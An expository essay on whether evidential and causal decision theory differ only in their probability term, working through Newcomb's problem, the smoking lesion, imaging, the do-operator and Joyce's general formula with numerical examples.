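# Whether Evidential and Causal Decision Theory Differ Only in How They Compute Counterfactuals

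## The claim and the terms it uses

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational person should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choice. Under both, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act, while CDT uses the probability that the outcome would result if she performed it. Often these probabilities are equal, and followers of both theories make the same choice. In a small family of unusual cases, the probabilities differ and so do the choices. Some writers conclude that the theories differ only in one step of a calculation.

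### Expected utility

An act is something the agent can do, such as placing a bet. An outcome is one way things may turn out, described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. She usually does not know which outcome an act will lead to, but she has a degree of belief in each, which decision theorists call her credence and treat as a probability. A credence need not rest on a record of similar events. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed gives the example of Red Cadeaux, a horse that in 2011 had never run in the Melbourne Cup. A bettor could not work out his chances from how often he had won that race, but could still be more or less confident that he would win.

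An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it, not its market price. Diamonds cost more than water, as Ahmed remarks, but the difference in price would not matter to a thirsty person.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ahmed's bettor must put a dollar on either Red Cadeaux or a rival, Dunaden. She is 75 percent confident that Red Cadeaux will win, and winning that bet is worth 8 to her. She gives Dunaden 25 percent, and winning on him is worth 10. Losing is worth 0 either way. The bet on Red Cadeaux has an expected utility of 0.75 × 8 = 6 and the bet on Dunaden 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she should back Red Cadeaux if she is to maximize expected utility. A bettor who looked only at the best possible result of each act would instead back Dunaden, and one who looked only at the worst would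 find the two bets equally good. Followers of EDT and CDT agree that an agent should maximize expected utility, which other people dispute.

The race is an easy case because the bet has no bearing on which horse wins, but many acts do have a bearing on what follows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her without fun and 5 with fun, while failing is worth −8 without fun and −2 with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6,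 so she should study.

### The two formulas

The corrected calculation needs the probability of passing *if* the student studies, and that "if" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads suggests a bias toward heads, so it is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't influence the next toss. Someone who asks how likely the second toss is to land heads if the first does may be asking about evidence or about influence.

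An agent evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it, and she can suppose this in two ways. The textbook's example is the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. A historian can add this to everything else she believes. Since she knows that Hitler never used such weapons, she infers that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Alternatively, she can ask what would have happened if the German programme had succeeded. She then sets aside what she knows about the later course of the war and concludes that Hitler would probably have used the weapons and might have won.

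Adding the supposition to one's beliefs is called conditioning when the beliefs are credences. The agent looks only at the possibilities in which the act A occurs, and asks what share of their probability belongs to those in which the outcome O occurs as well:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A)

This is the conditional probability of O given A, and it exists whenever P(A) is above zero. EDT ranks acts by their evidential expected utility:

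V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

Here u(O) is the utility of an outcome, or how much the agent wants it. The formula multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability given the act, and Σ means that these products are added up. Ahmed summarizes the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." V(A) measures how good the news that the agent does A would be.

CDT ranks acts by their causal expected utility:

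U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

The expression A □→ O abbreviates "if A were done, O would result", and P(A □→ O) is the agent's credence in that sentence. This credence is a counterfactual probability, meaning any probability that O would result if A were done, however the theorist computes it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes this formula as the earliest and simplest version of CDT. The formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. That assumption looks doubtful for a coin toss, and later versions drop it. All versions are meant to evaluate an act by what it would bring about and ignore what it merely indicates.

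### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Most of the argument has been about two stories. The physicist William Newcomb invented the more famous one in 1960. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all of this, and she wants only money.

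People who favour taking one box point out that almost everyone who took only the opaque box went home with $1 million, and almost everyone who took both went home with $1,000. People who favour taking both reply that her choice can't change whether the million is already in the opaque box, and that either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. A friend who could see inside would advise her to take both, whether or not the million was there. Followers of EDT take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million, while followers of CDT take both.

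The smoking lesion case replaces the predictor with a medical condition. A lesion, or in some versions a gene, causes cancer and also disposes people to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers even though smoking is harmless in this story. The agent would enjoy smoking but cares far more about not having cancer, and she must decide whether to smoke. The textbook recounts that tobacco companies promoted a common genetic cause to explain the cancer rates they could no longer deny. A 1983 dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, lists the case as "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like EDT. On CDT she should smoke, because smoking adds pleasure and doesn't change her risk. On the usual account, EDT implies that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Defenders of EDT dispute this, arguing that a smoker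 who notices her own craving already has any evidence that smoking could add.

In both stories, the less profitable or less pleasant act is correlated with something good that it does not cause. The Prisoner's Dilemma can have the same structure. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they think so much alike that each expects the other to reach the same decision, one prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too, but it has no influence on him. This case needs no superhuman predictor, which is one reason decision theorists do not dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction.

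### How the dispute arose

Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using only credences and utilities and no notion of cause. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced Newcomb's puzzle to philosophers. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), Nozick presented it as a conflict between Jeffrey's kind of expected utility and the principle of dominance, on which an agent should prefer an act that turns out better in every state of the world. At that point, agents seemed to have to choose between maximising expected utility and taking both boxes.

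In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed calculating expected utility with the probabilities of sentences of the form "if A were done, S would be the case" instead of conditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not cause the prediction, so the probability that the predictor would have forecast one box is the same whichever act the agent supposes. Expected utility calculated this way favours taking both boxes, which removes the conflict with dominance. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 discussion paper published in 1978. They introduced the symbols V, for an act's value as news, and U, for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. They held that U is the genuine expected utility, because a person weighing a major decision rationally asks "what would happen if he performed that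 act".

In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis set out his own version of the theory and suggested that the existing versions had more in common than they seemed to. He also made a lasting objection to Jeffrey's older theory, which he called simple, elegant and powerful, but "not quite right", because in Newcomb problems it recommends "managing the news" about matters the agent can't control.

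Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Nozick reported that the friends and students he asked divided almost evenly, and that nearly all of them found the answer obvious. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes his remark that each half thought the other was "just being silly". Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put the question to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 714 skipped it or said that they did not know the problem well enough. Among the remaining 1,071, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 31.19 percent for one box, 39.03 percent for two boxes and 30.81 percent for other answers. The total is slightly above 100 percent because respondents could choose more than one answer. Decision theorists favored two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same data, reports that 21 percent of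 them chose one box and 73 percent chose two, though there were only 48 of them. A philosopher's choice of boxes does not always show which decision theory they accept, since the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions some who take both boxes but look for a noncausal principle to justify doing so.

### "There's no other difference"

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum that often covers decision theory, includes a blunt statement of the claim that the two theories differ only in a calculation. The discussion began with the post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, written to defend EDT against the charge that it cannot deal with causal structure. The post proposes that an agent maximise expected utility using the probability of each outcome given the act, and leaves open how she estimates that probability. If she uses a causal model, she can arrive at CDT. If she estimates the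 probability from past data without regard to causes, she arrives at what the post calls naive EDT.

In the comments, the author laid this out as a three-step reduction. An agent first asks what to do, given what she knows. The answer is the act with the highest expected value, so she next asks what the expected value of each act is. To work that out, she needs her best guess at the probability of each outcome given each act. Her choice therefore reduces to estimating these probabilities, and any difference between EDT and CDT must lie in how they estimate them.

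One commenter agreed, saying that EDT conditions on a joint probability distribution, while CDT applies an operation called "do" to a causal graph, and "there's no other difference". A joint probability distribution is a table that gives a probability to every combination of the things in question, such as lesion, smoking and cancer. To condition on smoking, one removes the rows in which the agent does not smoke and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The operation do(A) sets the act from outside. It cuts the arrows that lead into the act, keeps those that lead from it, and computes the probabilities from the altered graph.

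A fire alarm example from the same discussion shows the contrast. Someone who hears the alarm should become more confident that there is a fire, but someone who sets it off by pressing a button should not. Conditioning on the alarm suits the first case, and do(alarm) suits the second.

The commenter called the difference "productive" and complained that the post obscured it. Another participant objected that if the post's formula can stand for either theory, the distinction between them becomes meaningless. A third asked why the method of calculation should matter, since a full box is more probable given one-boxing however one works it out. The answer was that P(O | A) and P(O | do(A)) are different quantities, and that in many models they lead to different choices.

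### Three readings of the claim

The remark can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

On a formal reading, the claim is that the formulas for EDT and CDT both sum utilities multiplied by probabilities and differ only in the probability term. This is clearly true of V(A) and U(A) as given above. It is less clear for CDT in general, because theorists have formulated the theory in several ways. Lewis, for example, used the agent's unconditional credences and put the causal information into his description of the possible states of the world. Whether every version of CDT differs from EDT in a single term that can be swapped is an algebraic question.

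A factual reading goes further and holds that the two camps disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what, and would choose alike if they settled them. Some disputes over Newcomb's problem do look like this. If the predictor sees the future, then the choice causes the prediction, and a follower of CDT who believed that would also take one box. One comment in the LessWrong discussion attributes the disagreement to backward causation. But the standard version of the problem rules out backward causation, and another comment points out that in the smoking lesion problem everyone accepts the same causal graph and the same probabilities. If followers of the two theories still choose differently there, the factual reading fails for that case.

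The remaining reading is normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do. Two people may agree on all the causes, conditional probabilities and counterfactual probabilities, and still disagree about which of those probabilities should guide the choice. The textbook describes the issue this way, as "whether the norms of practical rationality involve causal notions". The normative reading is compatible with the formal one, because a single small term in a formula can be the subject of a large dispute about rationality.

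An agent can know P(O | A) and P(A □→ O) exactly, find that they differ, and still have to decide which to multiply by her utilities. Her choice between EDT and CDT is then not a question of accuracy. The three-step reduction makes it easy to mistake the formal reading for the factual one, because its last step is a "best guess" at a probability. A guess normally has a right answer, so when two people guess differently, one is further from the truth.

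## Calculating an act's expected utility both ways

Newcomb's problem fits in a table with one row for taking only the opaque box (one-boxing) and one for taking both (two-boxing). Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to do either, and that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever she does. Her credence that she will one-box and find the million is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the other three credences follow the same way.

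| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.495 (she gets $1,000,000) | 0.005 (she gets $0) |
| Two-box | 0.005 (she gets $1,001,000) | 0.495 (she gets $1,000) |

She cares only about money, so a dollar can count as one unit of utility. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses the same credences in a worked version of the problem.

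### Jeffrey's formula

EDT needs only this table. To suppose that she one-boxes, the agent crosses out the bottom row and divides the top row's entries by their sum, 0.5. The probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99, and the probability of an empty box is 0.01. If she crosses out the top row instead, she gets 0.01 for the million and 0.99 for an empty box.

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

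V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $979,000.

This calculation sorts the possibilities by what is in the box. Jeffrey's formula lets the agent sort them however she likes:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)

The S's form a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and V(A and S) is the value of doing A when S is true. For example, she could use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The first has a probability of 0.99 whichever act she supposes. When the predictor is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000. When the predictor is wrong, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. The totals are again 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

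The two calculations give the same result because they add up the same numbers in a different order. A possible world is a complete way things might be. V(A) is the average utility of the worlds in which the agent does A, with each world w weighted by P(w | A). If S is true in w, then P(w | A) = P(S | A) × P(w | A and S). She can therefore average within each S first and then across the S's, and get the same V(A) whichever S's she picked.

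The partition can even consist of the outcomes themselves, which gives the formula for V(A) that uses P(O | A). *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calls this the state-free method. It illustrates the method with a choice between £10 for sure and a coin flip that pays £20 on heads, where nobody flips the coin if the agent takes the £10. "Heads" and "tails" are awkward as states because there may be no flip. The outcomes are easy to list, and both options have an expected utility of 10.

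The choice of partition matters much more if the agent weights outcomes by the plain credence P(S) instead of P(S | A). According to the same chapter, the states must then be independent of the acts, probabilistically for EDT and causally for CDT. The predictor has a 0.99 probability of being right whichever act the agent chooses, so EDT can partition by whether the predictor is right. Weighting by 0.99 and 0.01 gives EDT's two figures. The act doesn't affect what is in the box, so CDT can partition by the box's contents. The agent's plain credence that the box contains the million is 0.5, which gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

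### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent chooses. Then:

V(one-box) = 1,000,000p

V(two-box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each act is worth $500,500. Everitt and colleagues express the same condition as an error rate below 49.95 percent. A follower of EDT will therefore one-box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

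The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize. In general, the threshold equals one half plus half the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, so with $900,000 in the clear box it would be 0.95. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common when the stakes are high enough, since spouses predict each other's faithfulness and employers predict their employees' trustworthiness, often much better than chance. A predictor that is right 60 percent of the time exceeds the threshold only if the larger prize is more than five times the smaller.

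The predictor's accuracy may also differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is p₁ for one-boxers and p₂ for two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing whenever p₁ + p₂ is above 1.001. For example, if the predictor forecasts two-boxing for every two-boxer and for 99 out of 100 one-boxers, almost all one-boxers get nothing, yet one-boxing has an evidential value of $10,000 and two-boxing only $1,000. EDT's recommendation depends on how much more probable the million is given one act than given the other, and here a difference of one percentage point is enough to favour one-boxing.

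### Probabilities of counterfactuals

In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by P(A □→ O), her credence that O would result if she did A. The table has no entry for "if I one-boxed, I would get $1,000,000", so she has to work out in which cells that sentence is true. She reasons that the contents of the box were settled before she chose, so if the million is there, she would get it by one-boxing, even in the cell where she in fact two-boxes. Her credence in the sentence is therefore the sum of the left-hand column, 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, she is 0.5 confident that one-boxing would get her nothing.

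U(one-box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The figure of 0.5 depends on how she understands the counterfactual. Gallow imagines someone who two-boxed against a perfect predictor and won $1,000. One could say that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have won the million, or that the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing and she would have won nothing. Many people can hear both claims as true. The first is a backtracking counterfactual, because it involves reasoning from the supposed act back to what must have led to it.

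If the agent backtracks, she holds fixed whether the predictor is right and lets the contents of the box vary with her act. Her credence that she would get the million if she one-boxed is 0.99, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT. The formula therefore favours two-boxing only if the agent rules out backtracking. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English rules it out, since a man who insists on eight hours' sleep can truthfully say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the meaning they need.

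A common way to make the stipulation is to rank possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, and to count A □→ O as true if O is true in the most similar world where A is true. According to the textbook chapter, that world closely resembles the actual one up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough to let A happen, and then follows the actual laws of nature. The predictor made the forecast before the choice, so the forecast is the same in that world. The table does not include this ranking. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that there is no simple way to calculate the probability of A □→ O from the agent's credences in A and O, because that probability generally depends on the laws of nature and other facts.

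### Weighting by causal hypotheses

Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms divide up the problem by what the agent can influence. In Lewis's version, she lists the dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full statement of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her available acts. She then computes:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses. In the first, the million is in the box, so one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the second, the box is empty, so one-boxing would bring $0 and two-boxing $1,000. The agent's credence in each is 0.5. One-boxing therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000, and two-boxing has 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

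V is the same quantity as in Jeffrey's formula. The agent evaluates each act within each hypothesis, as a follower of EDT would, then averages the results using credences that do not depend on the act. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, explains why this removes an act's value as news. One-boxing is good news because it is evidence for the hypothesis that the million is there. Within a hypothesis that already specifies whether the million is there, one-boxing provides no further evidence about it.

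Skyrms preferred to avoid counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous. As Gallow reports, Skyrms's hypotheses specify the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence when she decides. In Newcomb's problem, these are again the contents of the box. She could divide the hypotheses more finely, for example by whether the predictor used a brain scan or a questionnaire, without changing either total. Gallow proves this for any two sets of hypotheses where one subdivides the other, provided that each hypothesis and act together fix the chances of the outcomes and that the agent's credences match those chances.

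Other divisions do change the totals. If she used "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as her hypotheses, with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, Lewis's formula would give 990,000 and 11,000. This division is illegitimate because, once the forecast is made, her choice determines whether it was right. The table does not show this, so anyone who uses the method needs a separate judgement about what lies outside her influence.

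### Imaging

Imaging applies the idea behind the similarity ranking directly to probabilities. To suppose that she one-boxes, the agent takes the probability of each world in which she two-boxes and moves it to the most similar world in which she one-boxes. The contents of the box stay the same, so the 0.005 probability of two-boxing with the million goes to one-boxing with the million, and the 0.495 for two-boxing with an empty box goes to one-boxing with an empty box.

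| | Original credence | After conditioning on one-boxing | After imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-box, million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the probability of the two-boxing worlds and rescales what remains, while imaging moves that probability to one-boxing worlds. Imaging on either act leaves a probability of 0.5 in each column, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

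The method needs an imaging function, which Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes as a rule that takes a world and returns a probability distribution over worlds in which the agent does the act. In Newcomb's problem, each world sends all its probability to a single world, but the rule can also split it. A world in which nobody flips a coin could send half its probability to a world with heads and half to a world with tails. As with counterfactuals, the result depends on what the rule holds fixed. If it kept the predictor right instead of keeping the boxes' contents the same, imaging would give EDT's figures.

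### The do-operator

The do-operator works on a causal graph. In the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent has a disposition to take one box or two, which causes both the forecast and her choice. The forecast determines the contents of the box, and the contents and her choice together determine the payoff. The graph lets one write the probability of any complete course of events as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

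P(d, f, a, o) = P(d) · P(f | d) · P(a | d) · P(o | a, f)

The letters stand for disposition, forecast, act and outcome. Suppose the two dispositions are equally likely, the predictor reads them perfectly, and people act on them 99 percent of the time. The probability of one-boxing and getting the million is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the same assumptions give the correct values for the rest of the table.

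To compute do(one-box), the agent deletes the factor for the act, P(a | d), and writes "one-box" wherever the act appears in the other factors:

P(d, f, o | do(one-box)) = P(d) · P(f | d) · P(o | one-box, f)

This is called the truncated factorisation. Deleting the factor cuts the arrow from the disposition to the act. The disposition to one-box still has a probability of 0.5 and leads to a forecast of one-boxing, so the probability that the opaque box contains the million is also 0.5. The expected utility is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

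The location of the one percent of errors in the graph does not matter. If people always acted on their dispositions and the predictor misread one in a hundred, the table would be the same, and the probability of the million after do(one-box) would still be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Everitt and colleagues use a simpler graph, with arrows from a single hidden state, the contents of the box, to the act and the payoff, and get the same result. Whether a person's own choice really amounts to cutting an arrow is a separate question.

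### The gap of $1,000

All four causal methods reduce to one number, the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Call it q:

U(one-box) = 1,000,000q

U(two-box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000q

The causal value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for any value of q. Suppose she becomes 90 percent confident that she will one-box, and still trusts the predictor to be right 99 percent of the time about either act. Her credence in the million rises to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the causal values rise to $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. If she is instead 90 percent confident that she will two-box, the causal values fall to $108,000 and $109,000. The evidential values stay at $990,000 and $11,000 in both cases, because her confidence in an act does not affect how probable the million is given that act.

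A follower of CDT who has just decided to take both boxes expects to win $11,000 on average, because she has the same conditional probabilities as a follower of EDT. The causal values, such as $501,000 for taking both boxes, are therefore not forecasts of what she will win. She takes both boxes because she believes that one-boxing would have left her with $1,000 less.

Everitt and colleagues also calculate what happens if the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. If she sees the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000 under both theories. If she sees an empty box, two-boxing again wins by $1,000. A follower of EDT who looks will therefore take both boxes. Foreseeing this, she values looking and then two-boxing at $501,000 if she treats only the looking as evidence, or at $11,000 if she also treats her later choice as evidence. Not looking and then one-boxing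 is worth $990,000, so she would rather not look. The textbook chapter adds that she should even pay £100,000 to stop someone from showing her the contents. For a follower of CDT, looking changes nothing, since her best plan is worth $501,000 either way.

The positions are reversed if she can pay to influence the forecast. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, she can sign a contract for $300,000 that changes the forecast to one-boxing and fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes anyway. Signing and then one-boxing is worth $700,000 on either theory. A follower of CDT signs because she values her best alternative at $501,000, while a follower of EDT refuses because she values one-boxing without the contract at $990,000.

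### When the causal methods disagree

Lewis played down the differences between the versions of CDT, but Armendt thought them philosophically significant. The versions agree about Newcomb's problem because it is settled what each act would lead to. In such cases, the credence that A would lead to O equals the sum of the credences in the dependency hypotheses on which it would. Substituting that sum for P(A □→ O) turns Gibbard and Harper's formula into Lewis's.

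Gibbard and Harper's formula and Lewis's can give different values for a bet on a coin toss. Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so the bettor loses either $99 or $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" is not true, and neither is "if I took the bet, I would lose $100", so her credence in each should be zero. Gibbard and Harper's formula multiplies both losses by zero, so the bet's value is zero and she may take it, which is absurd. Lewis's formula avoids this result because his hypotheses can specify chances instead of definite outcomes. On the hypothesis that each side of the coin has a chance of one half, the bet is worth −$99.50.

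Lewis's version in turn assumes that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, doubted this. He thought, for example, that there is no fact about the chance that an extra child, whom you never have, would have grown up to be a dentist. His own version uses imaging and requires only that an outcome's imaged probability be at least the chance the agent expects it would have, and at most one minus the chance she expects there would be of it not happening. If no chances are determinate, these bounds are 0 and 1. The formula still works in that case, but the agent has to supply the probability herself.

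The other disagreement concerns people who think they can foresee chance events. Suppose an agent can take $60 or a gamble that pays $100 if a certain atom decays. She is sure that the atom has a one-half chance of decaying, but on a hunch she is 80 percent confident that it will decay if she gambles. Lewis's formula uses her credence given the act and the hypothesis, so the gamble is worth $80 and she should take it. Howard Sobel's version, which uses imaging, weights the outcomes by their chances, so the gamble is worth $50. Rabinowicz argued that Lewis could not dismiss such hunches as irrational, because Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people based on whatever they actually believe. Lewis did not try to dismiss them. He had no firm view of these cases and found them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

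The do-operator sets a variable to a particular value, so it cannot evaluate an act such as "take the red box or the green one", which does not specify a value. The problem does not arise if all of an agent's options are specific. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) notes that a similarity ranking handles disjunctive acts without difficulty, and he uses imaging to extend the do-operator to them.

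### Acts with probability zero

EDT divides by the probability of the act, so it cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she will not do. If she is sure she will two-box, the top row of the table becomes zero, and the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0 / 0, which is undefined. She then cannot use EDT to compare one-boxing with two-boxing, although EDT would have recommended one-boxing before she became sure. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this problem can arise for any deterministic agent with a sufficiently accurate description of itself and its surroundings, since the description gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will take.

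The usual repair is to give every act a small probability. Everitt and colleagues require this of their agents' beliefs, even though their agents' choice rule always selects a single act. But the agent must still divide the small probability of one-boxing between the case where the box holds the million and the case where it is empty. If she assumes that the predictor would foresee a rare decision to one-box with the usual 99 percent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 again. If she instead assumes that she would one-box only through a random slip after the forecast, the million is as likely given one-boxing as given two-boxing, with a probability of 0.01 in each case. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT's recommendation can therefore depend on why the agent might one-box, but it does not depend on how small the probability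 is.

Soares and Fallenstein object to the repair on similar grounds. They imagine a machine that will take the best available act only if cosmic rays hit it. If the machine supposes that it takes that act, it should conclude that it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. The best act may therefore look worse than it is. They think the main problem is that, even when the fraction is defined, conditioning can bring in facts about what would have caused the act that are irrelevant to its merits.

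Lewis's formula can break down in the same way, because V(A and K) is also a conditional average. It requires a positive credence in every combination of an act with a hypothesis that the agent considers possible. A perfect predictor violates this requirement, since the agent then has credence 0.5 in one-boxing with the million, 0.5 in two-boxing with an empty box, and zero in the other combinations. Jeffrey's formula still works, and gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Lewis's formula requires the value of one-boxing with an empty box, which is undefined. Lewis's reply, which Rabinowicz quotes, is that an agent should never be absolutely certain, since that would be a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". Giving the zero-credence combinations a small probability is safer with this formula, because one-boxing with an empty box is worth nothing however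 unlikely it is and however it comes about.

Imaging avoids dividing by zero when an act has probability zero. If the agent is certain to two-box and has a credence of 0.01 that the million is in the box, imaging on one-boxing moves that 0.01 to one-boxing worlds with the million and the other 0.99 to one-boxing worlds without it. The expected value is then $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The do-operator also avoids the problem, because it deletes the act's probability instead of dividing by it.

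### What the causal methods need

The causal methods have a different weakness, which is that they give no answer without information that the table lacks. If the predictor sees the future, for example, the graph has an arrow from the act to the forecast and needs no disposition. The probability of one-boxing with the million is P(one-box) × P(forecast of one-boxing | one-box) = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the whole table is the same as before. But do(one-box) now deletes only the factor P(one-box), so the forecast still depends on the act. The million has a probability of 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000, and CDT recommends it. The same four credences fit both graphs, so a follower of CDT cannot choose an act from those credences alone.

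In Newcomb's problem, the problem's description supplies the missing information by ruling out backward causation. The information is harder to find for a real decision, which comes with no such description. Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT is underspecified because it needs a graph in which the agent's act is a single node. A real decision arises from many neurons or transistors, and it is not obvious where among them the act begins. Treating the decision as one node can also leave out something relevant, such as that one option takes more computation than another and might make the machine overheat.

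Gallow says that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce all wanted formulas that people with different views of causal influence could share. Joyce, for example, allowed a theorist to define the causal probabilities by counterfactuals, by objective chances or by a probabilistic theory of causation. Two followers of CDT can therefore accept the same formula and the same table but still need to agree about causation before they can calculate an act's expected utility.

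## Writing both calculations as one formula

Every calculation so far averages the utilities of outcomes, using the credences that the agent has when she supposes an act. Joyce built a general theory on this shared shape in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999):

Value of A = Σ P(w ‖ A) · u(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. P(w ‖ A) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that she does A, and the double bar does not specify how she supposes this. The formula is Jeffrey's if she conditions on A and Joyce's version of CDT if she uses imaging.

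*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) sets out some features that the two ways of supposing share. Both always produce a probability function, so the values are never negative and add up to one, and both give the supposed act a probability of one.

Joyce preferred the causal calculation, but his formula does not depend on that preference. According to Gallow, Joyce thought that evaluating an act means asking what would happen if it were done.

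### Joyce's representation theorem

A representation theorem starts from a person's preferences, since people don't have lists of numerical credences and utilities to consult. It shows that if those preferences satisfy certain conditions, one can assign her probabilities and utilities so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One typical condition is that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z.

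The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved such a theorem for Jeffrey's theory early on. CDT lacked one at first, which could look like a reason to prefer EDT. In the 1980s, Armendt supplied a foundation for CDT to put it "on an equal footing" with its competitors.

Joyce's theorem covers both theories. It starts from an agent's judgements, under a supposition, about which things she would prefer and which are more likely. She might judge, for example, that if she one-boxes, the million is more likely to be there than not. Joyce proved that if these judgements satisfy his conditions, a utility function and a rule of supposition represent them, and she ranks acts by the general formula. She follows EDT if she supposes by conditioning and CDT if she supposes causally. Her judgements of likelihood also fix her probabilities uniquely, which preferences alone do not do in Bolker's theorem.

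The theorem therefore undercuts any argument that only one of the theories describes a coherent agent. It also limits what coherence can settle, because it applies only to an agent who already has her judgements under supposition. It doesn't help her decide whether to count the million as more likely on the supposition that she one-boxes.

### The gap between the two values

Lewis's formula allows an exact comparison. As shown earlier, V(A) comes out the same whichever partition the agent uses, so she can use the dependency hypotheses:

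V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A and K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

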